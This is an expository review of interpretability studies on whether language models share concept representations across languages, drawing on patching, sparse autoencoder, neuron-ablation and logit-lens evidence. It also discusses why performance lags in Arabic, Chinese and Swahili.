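Suppose a prompt asks a model to translate the French word *citron* into English, and the model would normally write "lemon". A second prompt asks for the German translation of the Chinese word 书 ("book"). The researcher saves the hidden state at 书 in some layer and puts it in place of the state at *citron* in the same layer of the English run:

h(*citron*) ← h(书)

The remaining layers then work with the new state. The answer shows what the state carried:

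| The English run writes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "book" | The state carries the concept in a form the English run can use, and the output language comes from elsewhere |
| "Buch" | The state also carries the output language of the Chinese prompt |
| 书 | The state carries the Chinese word itself, and the model copies it |
| "lemon" | The state has no effect at this layer |
| Nonsense | The state doesn't fit the English run |

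An output of "lemon" doesn't show that the languages differ, because later positions in the prompt collect information from *citron* as the run proceeds. Once they have it, replacing the state at *citron* doesn't change the output.

### A concept without its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word to translate. The main pairing used a German-to-Italian source prompt and a French-to-Chinese target prompt, with a different concept to translate in each. They used 200 such pairs. They accepted every translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and excluded pairs whose possible answers began with the same token.

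They first replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", the results were:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | None |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | The language changes but the concept doesn't |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | Both change |

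The result for layers 12 to 16 is the informative one, because at that depth the last token's state already specifies the output language but not yet the concept, so the two can vary separately. In later layers the state contains something close to the finished answer, so transferring it naturally transfers the answer too. The lack of any effect in early layers isn't evidence of sharing either, because Dumas and colleagues got the same result with source prompts made of random words in random languages. The state at that position probably held nothing about the translation yet.

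The stage at which only the language changed was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues also note that a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so models don't always determine the language first.

Next, they replaced the state at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. Llama-2 then wrote 书 ("book") with high probability, provided the replacement began no later than layer 15. The concept came from a German word in a prompt that asked for Italian, but the model expressed it in Chinese.

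This still doesn't show that the state is independent of German. The model could have a separate routine for translating German into Chinese, and the patch might simply have supplied its input. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the states for the same concept from five prompts, in which the word was German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. If each state is a concept part c plus a language part, then:

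average state = c + (g + d + z + s + r) / 5

Here g, d, z, s and r are the five language parts, and the concept part is unchanged. Averaging made the correct answer more probable. The researchers argue that if concept and language were inseparable, the five versions should interfere with one another and make the correct answer less probable. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not help, so the benefit came from combining languages. Llama 2 70B, Aya 23 8B and the three other models above showed the same improvement.

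I think this is the best evidence so far for an exchangeable concept, though five separate routines could produce the same result. Each would receive a fifth of its usual signal, but all would favour 书, and their contributions could add up. Also, one of the five source words was Chinese, so the average already included the state for 书.

A further experiment avoids the second problem. The researchers inserted the averaged state into a prompt that asked for a definition. When the definition was to be in English or French, none of the source words were in that language. Llama-2's definitions were still about as close to BabelNet's as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly closer.

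The concepts all came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, such as books and lemons. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that abstract or culturally specific concepts could behave differently. The experiments also did not include Arabic.

### The opposite of "small"

Patching a whole hidden state transfers everything in it at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) works with individual features instead. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using circuit tracing, which follows how features activate one another from the prompt to the answer.

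In one test, Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It reported that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together they activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Features specific to one language were often near the input and the output, while the shared features were often in the middle layers.

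The researchers then swapped the features that represent the operation (opposite or synonym), the word (small or hot) and the language. If these parts are separate, replacing "small" with "hot" should change the answer from "big" to "cold" in English and from 大 to 冷 in Chinese. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that all three swaps worked well, although it also mentions a threshold of about fourfold activation for intervention.

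This goes further than finding the same features active in each language, because such features might be by-products, and here changing them changed the answer. Other work also suggests that a model can control its output language separately from the content. Harrasse and colleagues switched the output language of their small models by changing a few features in the final layers. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026), which studies why models sometimes switch to the wrong language, identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language.

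Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. If sharing continues to increase with size, the largest current models share more than the small open models used in most of this research. But larger models are usually also trained on more text, so the difference may not be due to size alone. And "the opposite of small" is an easy question about very common words, where one would expect the most sharing.

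### Grammatical features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was trained on 23 languages. They tested both models on all 23, including Arabic and Chinese. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 16 of each model, and a separate probe in each language for each grammatical category, such as past tense or feminine gender.

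They then estimated how much each feature contributes to each probe's score:

effect ≈ slope × change in the feature

The slope is how much the score rises when the feature rises by one unit. If the slope is 2 and the feature goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 6. This method, called attribution patching, avoids running the model again for every feature.

Brinkmann and colleagues took the 32 features with the largest effects for each language and category and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, reached 50% for some categories. For two languages, that would mean about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

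Switching off every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists cut the Llama probes' accuracy to 61% on average. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%. So a fairly small set of widely shared features accounts for most of what the probes detect.

Those tests show what the probes use, which may differ from what the model uses. To test the model itself, the researchers changed the values of single features while it translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a verb's tense or a pronoun's gender, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. However, some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

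The evidence is weaker for Chinese and Arabic. Neither language was in the translation tests, and Chinese doesn't mark gender or tense on its words, so there is less grammar to compare. The SAE was also trained mostly on English text. When the researchers replaced Llama's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 93% of the predictive benefit of those states in English but only 81% in Chinese. They give no figure for Arabic. What the SAE fails to reconstruct could include features specific to Chinese, which would make the overlap look larger than it is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues focused on English and Chinese, and found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages handle a point of grammar in the same way.

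*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare features in the early, middle and late layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Shared features dominated the early layers, while the middle layers had both shared and language-specific ones. All five languages had features of their own, which counts against the idea that the model processes every language through English.

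Sharing is greatest in early layers, which is odd because the concept-space view predicts the least sharing there. Features for punctuation or position in the sentence might explain this, since they can be the same in every language without carrying any meaning.

The study also tested indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gemma did worse in Arabic, which the researchers attribute to weak feature activation and to the splitting of Arabic words into many tokens. Steering the Arabic states towards the multilingual ones, especially in early layers, improved performance. This is good evidence that the position of the Arabic states affects performance on this task, but weaker evidence about the role of tokenisation, because steering doesn't change how the text is split.

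### Switching off shared neurons

If a model uses the same components for several languages, damaging those components should impair its performance in all of them. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili.

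A neuron here is one row or column of a weight matrix. Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as related to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changed the model's internal output on 1,000 sampled sentences in that language. They called it shared if it was related to all six languages. Shared neurons made up about 0.3% of each model, and the other neurons related to any one language made up about another 0.3%.

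They then switched off one group at a time and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference, whereas switching off either of the selected groups badly damaged the models. To compare the groups, the researchers calculated:

importance = (perplexity increase per shared neuron) / (perplexity increase per exclusive neuron)

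In older models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons raised perplexity in every language far more than switching off the exclusive ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Newer models in the same series also had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and this ratio rose with their scores on multilingual tests.

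The experiment shows only that all six languages depend on the same small set of neurons. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that doesn't belong to any language, but some of these neurons might do basic work that any text requires, such as keeping hidden states in a normal range. Removing them would ruin the model's Chinese and English even if it stored its knowledge of each language separately.

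The measure also exaggerates the contrast, because perplexity grows exponentially with a model's average prediction error. Suppose a model's perplexity is 10. If switching off one group raises the error by 2, perplexity rises to about 74. If switching off another raises the error by 7, perplexity rises to about 11,000. The second increase in perplexity is about 170 times the first, though the increase in error is only 3.5 times as large.

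The term "exclusive" is also misleading, because it covers every neuron that is related to a language but not shared by all six. A neuron that matters in English, Chinese, French, German and Thai but not in Swahili counts as exclusive in each of those five. The method could therefore miss a good deal of sharing between English and Chinese.

The researchers also gave three Llama models more training on general text, changing only one group of neurons at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised scores on the mathematics test MGSM by 4.0 points on average, while training random neurons lowered them by 0.6. This suggests the groups are meaningful, but the scores are noisy. In Llama-3.2-3B, even training random neurons raised the German score by 6 points.

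### Swapping features between solutions to the same problem

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) is the most thorough test of exchangeability. It compared five models on MGSM. Each model attempted 250 problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but not Arabic, and wrote out its reasoning in the language of the problem. The researchers kept only the problems a model solved in all six languages, then replayed the solutions and recorded the hidden states.

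They chose the layers where CKA between languages was highest and trained an SAE on each one. The SAEs represented every hidden state with at most 128 active features. The shared fraction is the number of features active in both languages, divided by 128.

To test whether those shared features could be exchanged, they took a state from, say, the English solution and one from the Chinese solution to the same problem. They replaced the English values of the shared features with the Chinese ones and left the other features unchanged. For example, if three features have the values (3, 2, 0) in English and (5, 0, 1) in Chinese, only the first is active in both, so the new English values are (5, 2, 0). They then converted the features back into a hidden state, added the part of the original state that the SAE had not captured, and let the model continue its run.

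They measured the disruption at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer, by comparing the model's predictions for the next token with (q) and without (p) the swap:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

KL is 0 if the predictions are identical. If a swap changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, KL is about 0.09. Dividing KL by the number of swapped features makes the models easier to compare. With ten swapped features, the score in this example would be about 0.009. A lower score means the features are more exchangeable.

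Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second SAE on each layer, with an extra term in its training:

extra loss = −log(similarity to states from the same problem / similarity to all states)

This rewards the SAE for giving similar features to states from the same problem, whatever the language. CKA between the SAE's features rose at nearly every layer, even though it isn't directly optimised. The last column shows how often swapping the second SAE's shared features was less disruptive than swapping the first's.

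| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Average rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

In both Qwen models, sharing generally increased with depth. Llama's CKA similarity score increased the most, but its features became easier to exchange in fewer than half of its layers. A higher similarity score is therefore a poor guide to whether one language's states can replace another's.

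### Why Qwen and Gemma differ

Bogdanov and Huang argue that the extra training helps when languages already share some of their features. In layers with 15 to 60% sharing, nearly all of them in the Qwen models, the average number of shared features rose from 53 to 77 and the total disruption fell by 41%. Gemma already shared almost all its features between languages, so training could add few more. That would explain why Gemma didn't improve, but not why its total disruption more than doubled.

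Part of Qwen's improvement may also be an artefact of the second SAE reconstructing hidden states less accurately. The swap leaves the unreconstructed part of a state untouched, so it can disrupt less when the SAE captures less of the state. In Qwen3-1.7B, the reconstruction error was especially large at layers 16 and 19 (3.2 and 4.2 times that of the ordinary SAE), and disruption per feature also fell most at those layers, by 92 to 93%. This can't be the whole explanation, because reconstruction also got worse in Gemma, where disruption increased.

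The retraining changed only the SAEs, so the models' hidden states stayed the same. If the same Qwen states look more exchangeable through one SAE than through another, then how exchangeable Qwen's features are depends on which SAE is used.

### What the controls show

The researchers compared some of the swaps with two alternatives, one using features from a different problem and the other using features from the right problem but with the values shuffled among the shared features. If the features carry something specific to the problem, both alternatives should be more disruptive than the original swap. The alternative was more disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons.

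One of the three failures concerns Gemma. With the ordinary SAE, features from a different problem were slightly less disruptive (0.0081 per feature) than features from the same problem in another language (0.0088). Bogdanov and Huang explain that Gemma shares about 90% of its features whatever the problem. A 90% overlap between English and Chinese is therefore little evidence that Gemma represents a problem's content in the same way in both languages.

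Gemma's high figure may have a technical cause. The researchers trained the SAEs on rescaled hidden states but applied them to the original ones for the swaps. If Gemma's original states all share a few very large values, the same features could rank highest for almost any text. When the researchers repeated the swaps with rescaled states at a few layers, the second SAE still did better in both Qwen layers, but the result reversed in three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The check produced no usable result for Gemma.

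The features that languages shared most consistently were rather superficial. Several activated on the full stop or colon at the end of the reasoning, and one on the word that introduces the answer, such as *ist* in German or *es* in Spanish. These features show that the models detect the same stage of a solution in several languages, but not that they do the arithmetic in the same way.

The same-language control replayed a single solution, so the two sets of features were identical and the swap changed nothing. Swapping features between two different English solutions to the same problem would have shown how much disruption comes from different wording alone. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the disruption between English and Chinese is due to the language.

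### When a replaced state misleads

A patched state may be unlike any that the model produces on its own. An average over five languages might not match the state from any real prompt, and Brinkmann and colleagues often had to push features beyond their normal range. The model's response to such a state may not reflect how it normally works. This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. If a Chinese state makes an English run output "book", the right word is unlikely to be an accident. A breakdown, however, could result from a constant offset between Chinese and English states. Researchers can test for that by subtracting the Chinese average and adding the English one before inserting the state.

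Feature counts depend on the SAE's dictionary size and on the mixture of languages in its training text. An SAE with a large dictionary might learn separate features for largeness in English and in Chinese, where a smaller one would learn a single feature for both. The percentages for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B therefore can't be ranked against one another. Patching whole hidden states, as Dumas and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it doesn't need a dictionary.

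Keeping only problems that a model solves in every language probably biases the results towards sharing. If Llama fails a problem in Chinese because it represents the Chinese version differently, that problem is excluded, and the remaining problems are those whose representations are most likely to match across languages. The selection was much stricter for Llama (60 of 250 problems kept) than for Qwen3-4B (202 kept), yet Llama shared far fewer features, so the selection doesn't explain the difference between the models. To measure its effect within one model, researchers could run the same swaps on problems that the model solves in English but not in Chinese.

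None of these studies ran the basic experiment for Arabic, which is to take a complete hidden state from an Arabic prompt and insert it into an English run. Dumas and colleagues' method would need little change to do this, but a patch in an early layer could fail if the model has not yet combined the tokens of an Arabic word into a representation of the whole word.

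## Unequal performance despite shared middle layers

If the middle layers of a model represent the same content in English, Chinese and Arabic, why does the model sometimes answer worse in Chinese or Arabic? Shared layers are only useful if the model gets from the question to the right state and from that state to the right words. Suppose someone asks in Arabic for the capital of Canada. The model can go wrong in three places:

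| Place | What might happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the meaning from the input | The model misreads كندا (Canada) | Supply an English translation and see whether the answer improves |
| Computing with the meaning | The model understands the question but retrieves Toronto | See whether the error remains when the model has the translation |
| Putting the result into Arabic words | The model retrieves Ottawa but writes تورنتو (Toronto) | Look for the right answer in earlier layers or in the written reasoning |

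### Dividing the gap among the three places

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, estimated how much failures of understanding, reasoning and expression each contribute to the performance gap between languages. They used models that write out their reasoning, mostly in English, before answering in the language of the question. To remove failures of understanding, they started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question. To remove failures of expression, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response. They attributed the remaining gap to reasoning.

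The two changes can overlap, so they averaged the gain from the translation with and without the other change:

understanding = ½ [(score with translation − original score) + (score with both changes − score with answer from reasoning)]

On easy mathematics problems in Arabic, Qwen3-4B gives ½ [(92.5 − 89.6) + (92.3 − 89.3)] = 2.95 points. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

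| Questions | Gap to English | Understanding | Expression | Remainder ("reasoning") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, easy | 6.9 | 2.95 | 0 | 3.95 |
| Arabic, medium | 5.9 | 4.35 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| German, easy | 8.5 | 1.85 | 0 | 6.65 |
| Swahili, easy | 67.2 | 58.55 | 2.25 | 6.4 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the gap. That is clearly true of Swahili, whose very large gap gives it a lot of weight in their average. For Arabic, the result depends on the test. Each set has only 125 questions per language, so 2.95 points is fewer than four questions.

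The German result is a reason to doubt that the remainder reflects bad reasoning. It is not obvious why the model would reason badly in English about a German question when it has just read the translation. Errors in the German questions, like those Peter and colleagues found in MGSM, could produce the same remainder.

Expressing the answer contributes almost nothing here, but the answers to these problems are mostly numbers, which are easy to write in any language. Expression can matter much more when the answer is a word. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a large proportion of poor answers in other languages occur because models solve the task internally but fail to translate the result. Its evidence comes from translating single words from three languages into 36, a task that consists mostly of finding the right word.

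Other studies also find that the causes of errors differ between tasks. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that when models reasoned in English about MGSM problems, mistranslating the question caused 77% of the wrong answers in languages with little training text and 30% in those with a lot. GPT-4o-mini judged the cause of each error. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions that require facts from two documents. Most of the difficulty came from reasoning errors, but answers in the wrong language also became more common for Arabic and Chinese questions when a document was in another language.

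In that study, changing the language of the document for the first step lowered the average score by 0.83 points, compared with 8.49 points for the second. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, which the second document normally contains, so part of the larger drop may come from translating the answer.

### A score for how multilingual a feature is

Harrasse and colleagues looked for the causes inside models they trained themselves. They trained eight models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the text and the other languages sharing the rest equally. Four had 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters and were trained on web text. The other four had 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters and were trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of the four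 languages other than English.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on each model. Unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it learns to predict what the feed-forward parts of the current and later layers add, so researchers can trace how one feature influences features in later layers.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, they took the 100 text sequences that activated it most and calculated the share p of those sequences in each language. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

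score = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log 5

A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one split evenly between English and French scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1. A layer's score gives more weight to features that are active more often.

In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, regardless of the proportion of English. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

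A high score doesn't show that a feature means the same thing in each language. But the researchers also traced how the models completed particular sentences, and found groups of middle-layer features that were shared across several languages for the same content, such as the seasons or the days of the week. Features for prepositions remained largely specific to one language, which fits Schut and colleagues' finding that function words rarely appear in English in the middle layers.

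### Missing and weak features in Arabic

One of the test prompts was "The opposite of 'men' is", translated into each language. Harrasse and colleagues found two competing groups of features. One group, which they labelled "Men&Women", led to the right answer, while the other copied "men" from the prompt. In Arabic, the Men&Women group was missing from the model trained on 90% English but appeared in the model trained on 50% English.

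The model had a group of features that could produce the answer, but the Arabic prompt didn't activate it, so the computation failed in the middle despite the shared layers. Lack of data is a likely reason. The 12-layer models were trained on 3.55 billion tokens. When 90% of those were English, each of the other languages had only about 89 million.

To restore the correct answer, the researchers added the directions d of the missing features to the hidden state:

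h′ = h + α (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

They tried values of α from 1 to 30 for the Men&Women features and from −30 to −1 for the copying features. With suitable values, the model gave the right answer. Arabic was the only language in which the model trained on 20% English failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all". Strengthening a group labelled "Say Sports" in the same way corrected this.

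These repairs show that the features can produce the right answer in Arabic. They are weaker evidence that the lack of those features caused the error, because adding enough of a feature that favours "sports" will make almost any model output "sports". A stricter test would choose α on some prompts, apply it to others, and compare the result with the effect of adding unrelated features at the same strength.

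Arabic also had a disadvantage at the input. Although the tokeniser was trained on balanced data, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.53 per English word. 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English, which suggests that attached particles don't fully explain the difference. For example, the tokeniser split the Arabic for "the radar", *al-radar*, into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. Fragmentation gave the early layers more to reassemble and was associated with weaker links from the input to the features needed for the answer.

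Harrasse and colleagues attribute the unequal performance to the structure of Arabic, because the shared tokeniser seemed to divide its vocabulary fairly. But they tested only one tokeniser. Von Rad and colleagues compared four and found that a better one brought the models' internal representations of Arabic and English closer together but didn't improve transfer from English to Arabic.

Harrasse and colleagues trained models further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the changed features became stronger and made words in the target language more probable. The researchers conclude that weak features in the late layers are part of the reason for poor performance. But further training on Arabic reinforces anything that makes Arabic words more likely, and the last layers are the most direct place to do that.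 Those layers might change most even if the worst problem were earlier.

### How far the results from small models extend

A model with 177.6 million parameters is hundreds of times smaller than many current ones, so its failures probably don't carry over to them. Large models can name the opposite of "men" in Arabic. The rise and fall of multilingual features is more likely to generalize, because Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, the score jumped unexpectedly at the last layer, which they suspect came from the transcoder's training.

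The 4-layer models did not show this pattern, and their layers all had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern emerges only once a model reaches a certain size. But the 4-layer models were also trained on different text, so size may not be the only reason. Training a 4-layer model on the web text would separate the two explanations.

Harrasse and colleagues report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can meet that definition for two languages only if those sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so overlaps this large are impossible. The calculation must have used some other definition, so the figures can't be relied on.

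### Facts lost near the output

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) studies facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in another language. The researchers used 2,619 facts in 17 languages, with translated questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 languages, including Chinese, and BLOOM-560M in seven, including Chinese and Arabic.

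A logit lens analysis measured the rank of the correct answer at each layer, both in the language of the question and in English. In Llama-2, both ranks improved from about layer 12 of 32. From layer 28, the rank of the English answer worsened, while the rank of the answer in the question's language kept improving. In BLOOM, the same two changes began at layers 15 and 19 of 24.

They also compared hidden states across languages for matching questions, for questions about the same relation but different subjects (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and for questions about different relations. Similarity fell first for questions about different relations, at around layer 9, and next for questions about different subjects. Matching questions stayed similar until the change to the target language. The shared part of the state therefore includes the particular fact as well as the form of the question.

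When the final answer was wrong, the correct answer usually still rose in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only near the end. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 favoured "Ottawa" in the middle layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Asked for the capital of West Germany, it favoured "Bonn" but answered 柏林 (Berlin). If a Chinese question leads the model to "Ottawa" internally, a wrong Chinese answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from a separate Chinese store.

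However, Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the target language. If "Toronto" ranked close behind "Ottawa" in the middle layers, the model might never have settled on Ottawa, and the error would have begun before the model switched to Chinese. They also chose facts the model could recall in English, so the results don't show what share of all Chinese errors happen this way.

To repair the errors, they replaced the last layers with a simple linear function for each language:

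h(final) ≈ W h(earlier) + b

The shortcut was fitted on 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached only 72.3% in Llama-2 and lowered BLOOM's accuracy. The last layers therefore seem to lose some correct answers. But the shortcut starts at layer 30 in Llama-2, two layers after the change to the target language begins, so it replaces only the end of that process. It could also have learned which answers are common for each relation, such as the names of continents.

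For Arabic, all of this evidence comes from BLOOM-560M, a very small model from 2022. Its middle layers are also harder to read with the logit lens, because they tend to decode to a mixture of European languages instead of mainly English.

### Alignment with English, one question at a time

Models tend to do better in languages whose hidden states are closer to those for English. But those languages also tend to have more training text, so the correlation doesn't show that this similarity helps. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) compared questions within the same language instead.

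Suppose a story begins "I am a cat" and can end with "Meow!" or "Woof!". One score counts the French version as aligned if the story with each French ending is closer to its English translation than to the English story with the other ending. A stricter score also requires each translation pair to be closer together than the two versions with different endings are in either language, which helps exclude accidental matches. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of Hindi stories passed the first test but only 64.9% passed the stricter one. A third score uses translation retrieval on the passages alone.

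The comparisons used only questions that the model answered correctly in English. In 30 of the 33 comparisons, the questions it also got right in the other language were more often aligned than those it got wrong. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant, and the 33 comparisons reuse the same questions with three scores. Alignment is therefore associated with success, but it doesn't reliably predict success on an individual question. Difficult passages might also be harder both to align and to answer questions about.

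Patching gives better evidence of cause. Ravisankar and colleagues took 148 reading questions that Llama answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, and copied hidden states from the English run into the Italian one. Replacing the state at the second-to-last token at layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Because the model answers with a letter, the English state might have carried only that letter, so as a control they patched in a state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. The correction rate was 41.2 percentage points higher with the matching state than with this control.

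This is good evidence that part of an English state works in an Italian run, which is level (e), and that the failure usually happened before the final layers. It doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the Italian text or reasoned badly about it. The control doesn't rule out that the English state already contains the content of the right answer by layer 14. The Llama 3.1 experiments didn't include Arabic or Chinese, so the same patches might work less well in those languages.

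### Answers that come before the written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may work out the answer in that text, or it may reach the answer internally first. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this in 11 languages, including Chinese but not Arabic. The study used three versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and made each model reason in the language of the question.

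They cut the written reasoning off at various points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately. They also checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the visible text. At each cut-off r, a(r) is the model's accuracy and g(r) is the proportion of its correct answers that were already visible. The latent reasoning score is the average, over all cut-offs, of:

a(r) × (1 − g(r))

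For example, if the model answers 40% of questions correctly after seeing a tenth of its reasoning, and a quarter of those answers were already visible, that point contributes 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. These are some of the results on MGSM:

| Language | Average accuracy, 7B | Latent score, 7B | Average accuracy, 32B | Average g, 32B | Latent score, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
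| Chinese | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With no written reasoning, the models solved about 20% of the problems in English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is strong in languages with a lot of training text and weak in those with little.

But a low score can have other causes. The largest model scored lower in Chinese than in Japanese even though it was more accurate in Chinese, partly because it wrote the answer down earlier. The Swahili score is low largely because the model gets fewer problems right at any point. An answer also counts as latent if the visible reasoning includes every step except the last sum. For example, answering 17 after "3 × 4 = 12, and then we add 5" takes very little hidden reasoning.

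On harder competition problems, the largest model's latent score fell to 0.06 in English and 0.03 in Chinese. The models seem to need the written steps for difficult problems in every language, even if they can do some school mathematics internally. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the models had memorised some of the problems, but report that memorisation doesn't explain all the early answers in languages with a lot of text.

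They then used the logit lens and hidden-state similarity to compare how answers developed across layers. The process was much the same in every language and generally resembled the English one, especially for problems the model solved. They interpret this as a reasoning pathway centred on English. The logit lens is weak evidence that the pathway is centred on English, because the answers are numbers, which aren't specific to any language. If 17 becomes probable at the same layer in English and Chinese, the two computations may be similar, but this doesn't show that the model is using English.

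### Traces of the second language

If the middle layers' representations of concepts were entirely independent of language, training a model on Chinese as well as English shouldn't change how its English concepts relate to one another. *Double Trouble* tests this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages, which included Chinese but not Arabic.

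The researchers first found the rotation that best matched the hidden states of an English-only model and a bilingual one on 3,000 common English words. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. For example, they measured whether "wedding dress" was closer to "red" or to "white". Two English-only models also differ by chance, so they subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds:

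effect = difference between English-only and bilingual − average difference between English-only runs

The effect was above zero in all 32 comparisons and largest, on average, in the middle layers. These are the medians over the eight languages:

| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

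The upper row is better evidence of the second language's effect, because less exposure to English can't explain the results there. But the bilingual models in that row had twice as much training in total. In the lower row, they had the same total training but only half as much English. Comparing models with different second languages avoids both problems, and some concepts moved in opposite directions depending on that language. But the researchers trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

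The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Differences along the contrasts averaged 0.014 in the input vectors and 0.386 in the hidden states. But the difference in each concept's 25 nearest neighbours fell from 0.029 in the input vectors to 0.015 in the hidden states, and its standard deviation was as large as its average. Concepts moved relative to the chosen contrasts while mostly keeping the same neighbours. The researchers didn't test whether this movement changes what the models write.

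This is evidence against a fully neutral concept space, at least in small models, but not against a shared one. If a model kept English and Chinese entirely apart, learning Chinese would barely change its English concepts, except by competing for the model's limited capacity. A shared space would reflect how words are used in both languages. In a model trained mostly on English, that space could fit English associations better than Chinese or Arabic ones, so sharing it wouldn't guarantee equal performance.
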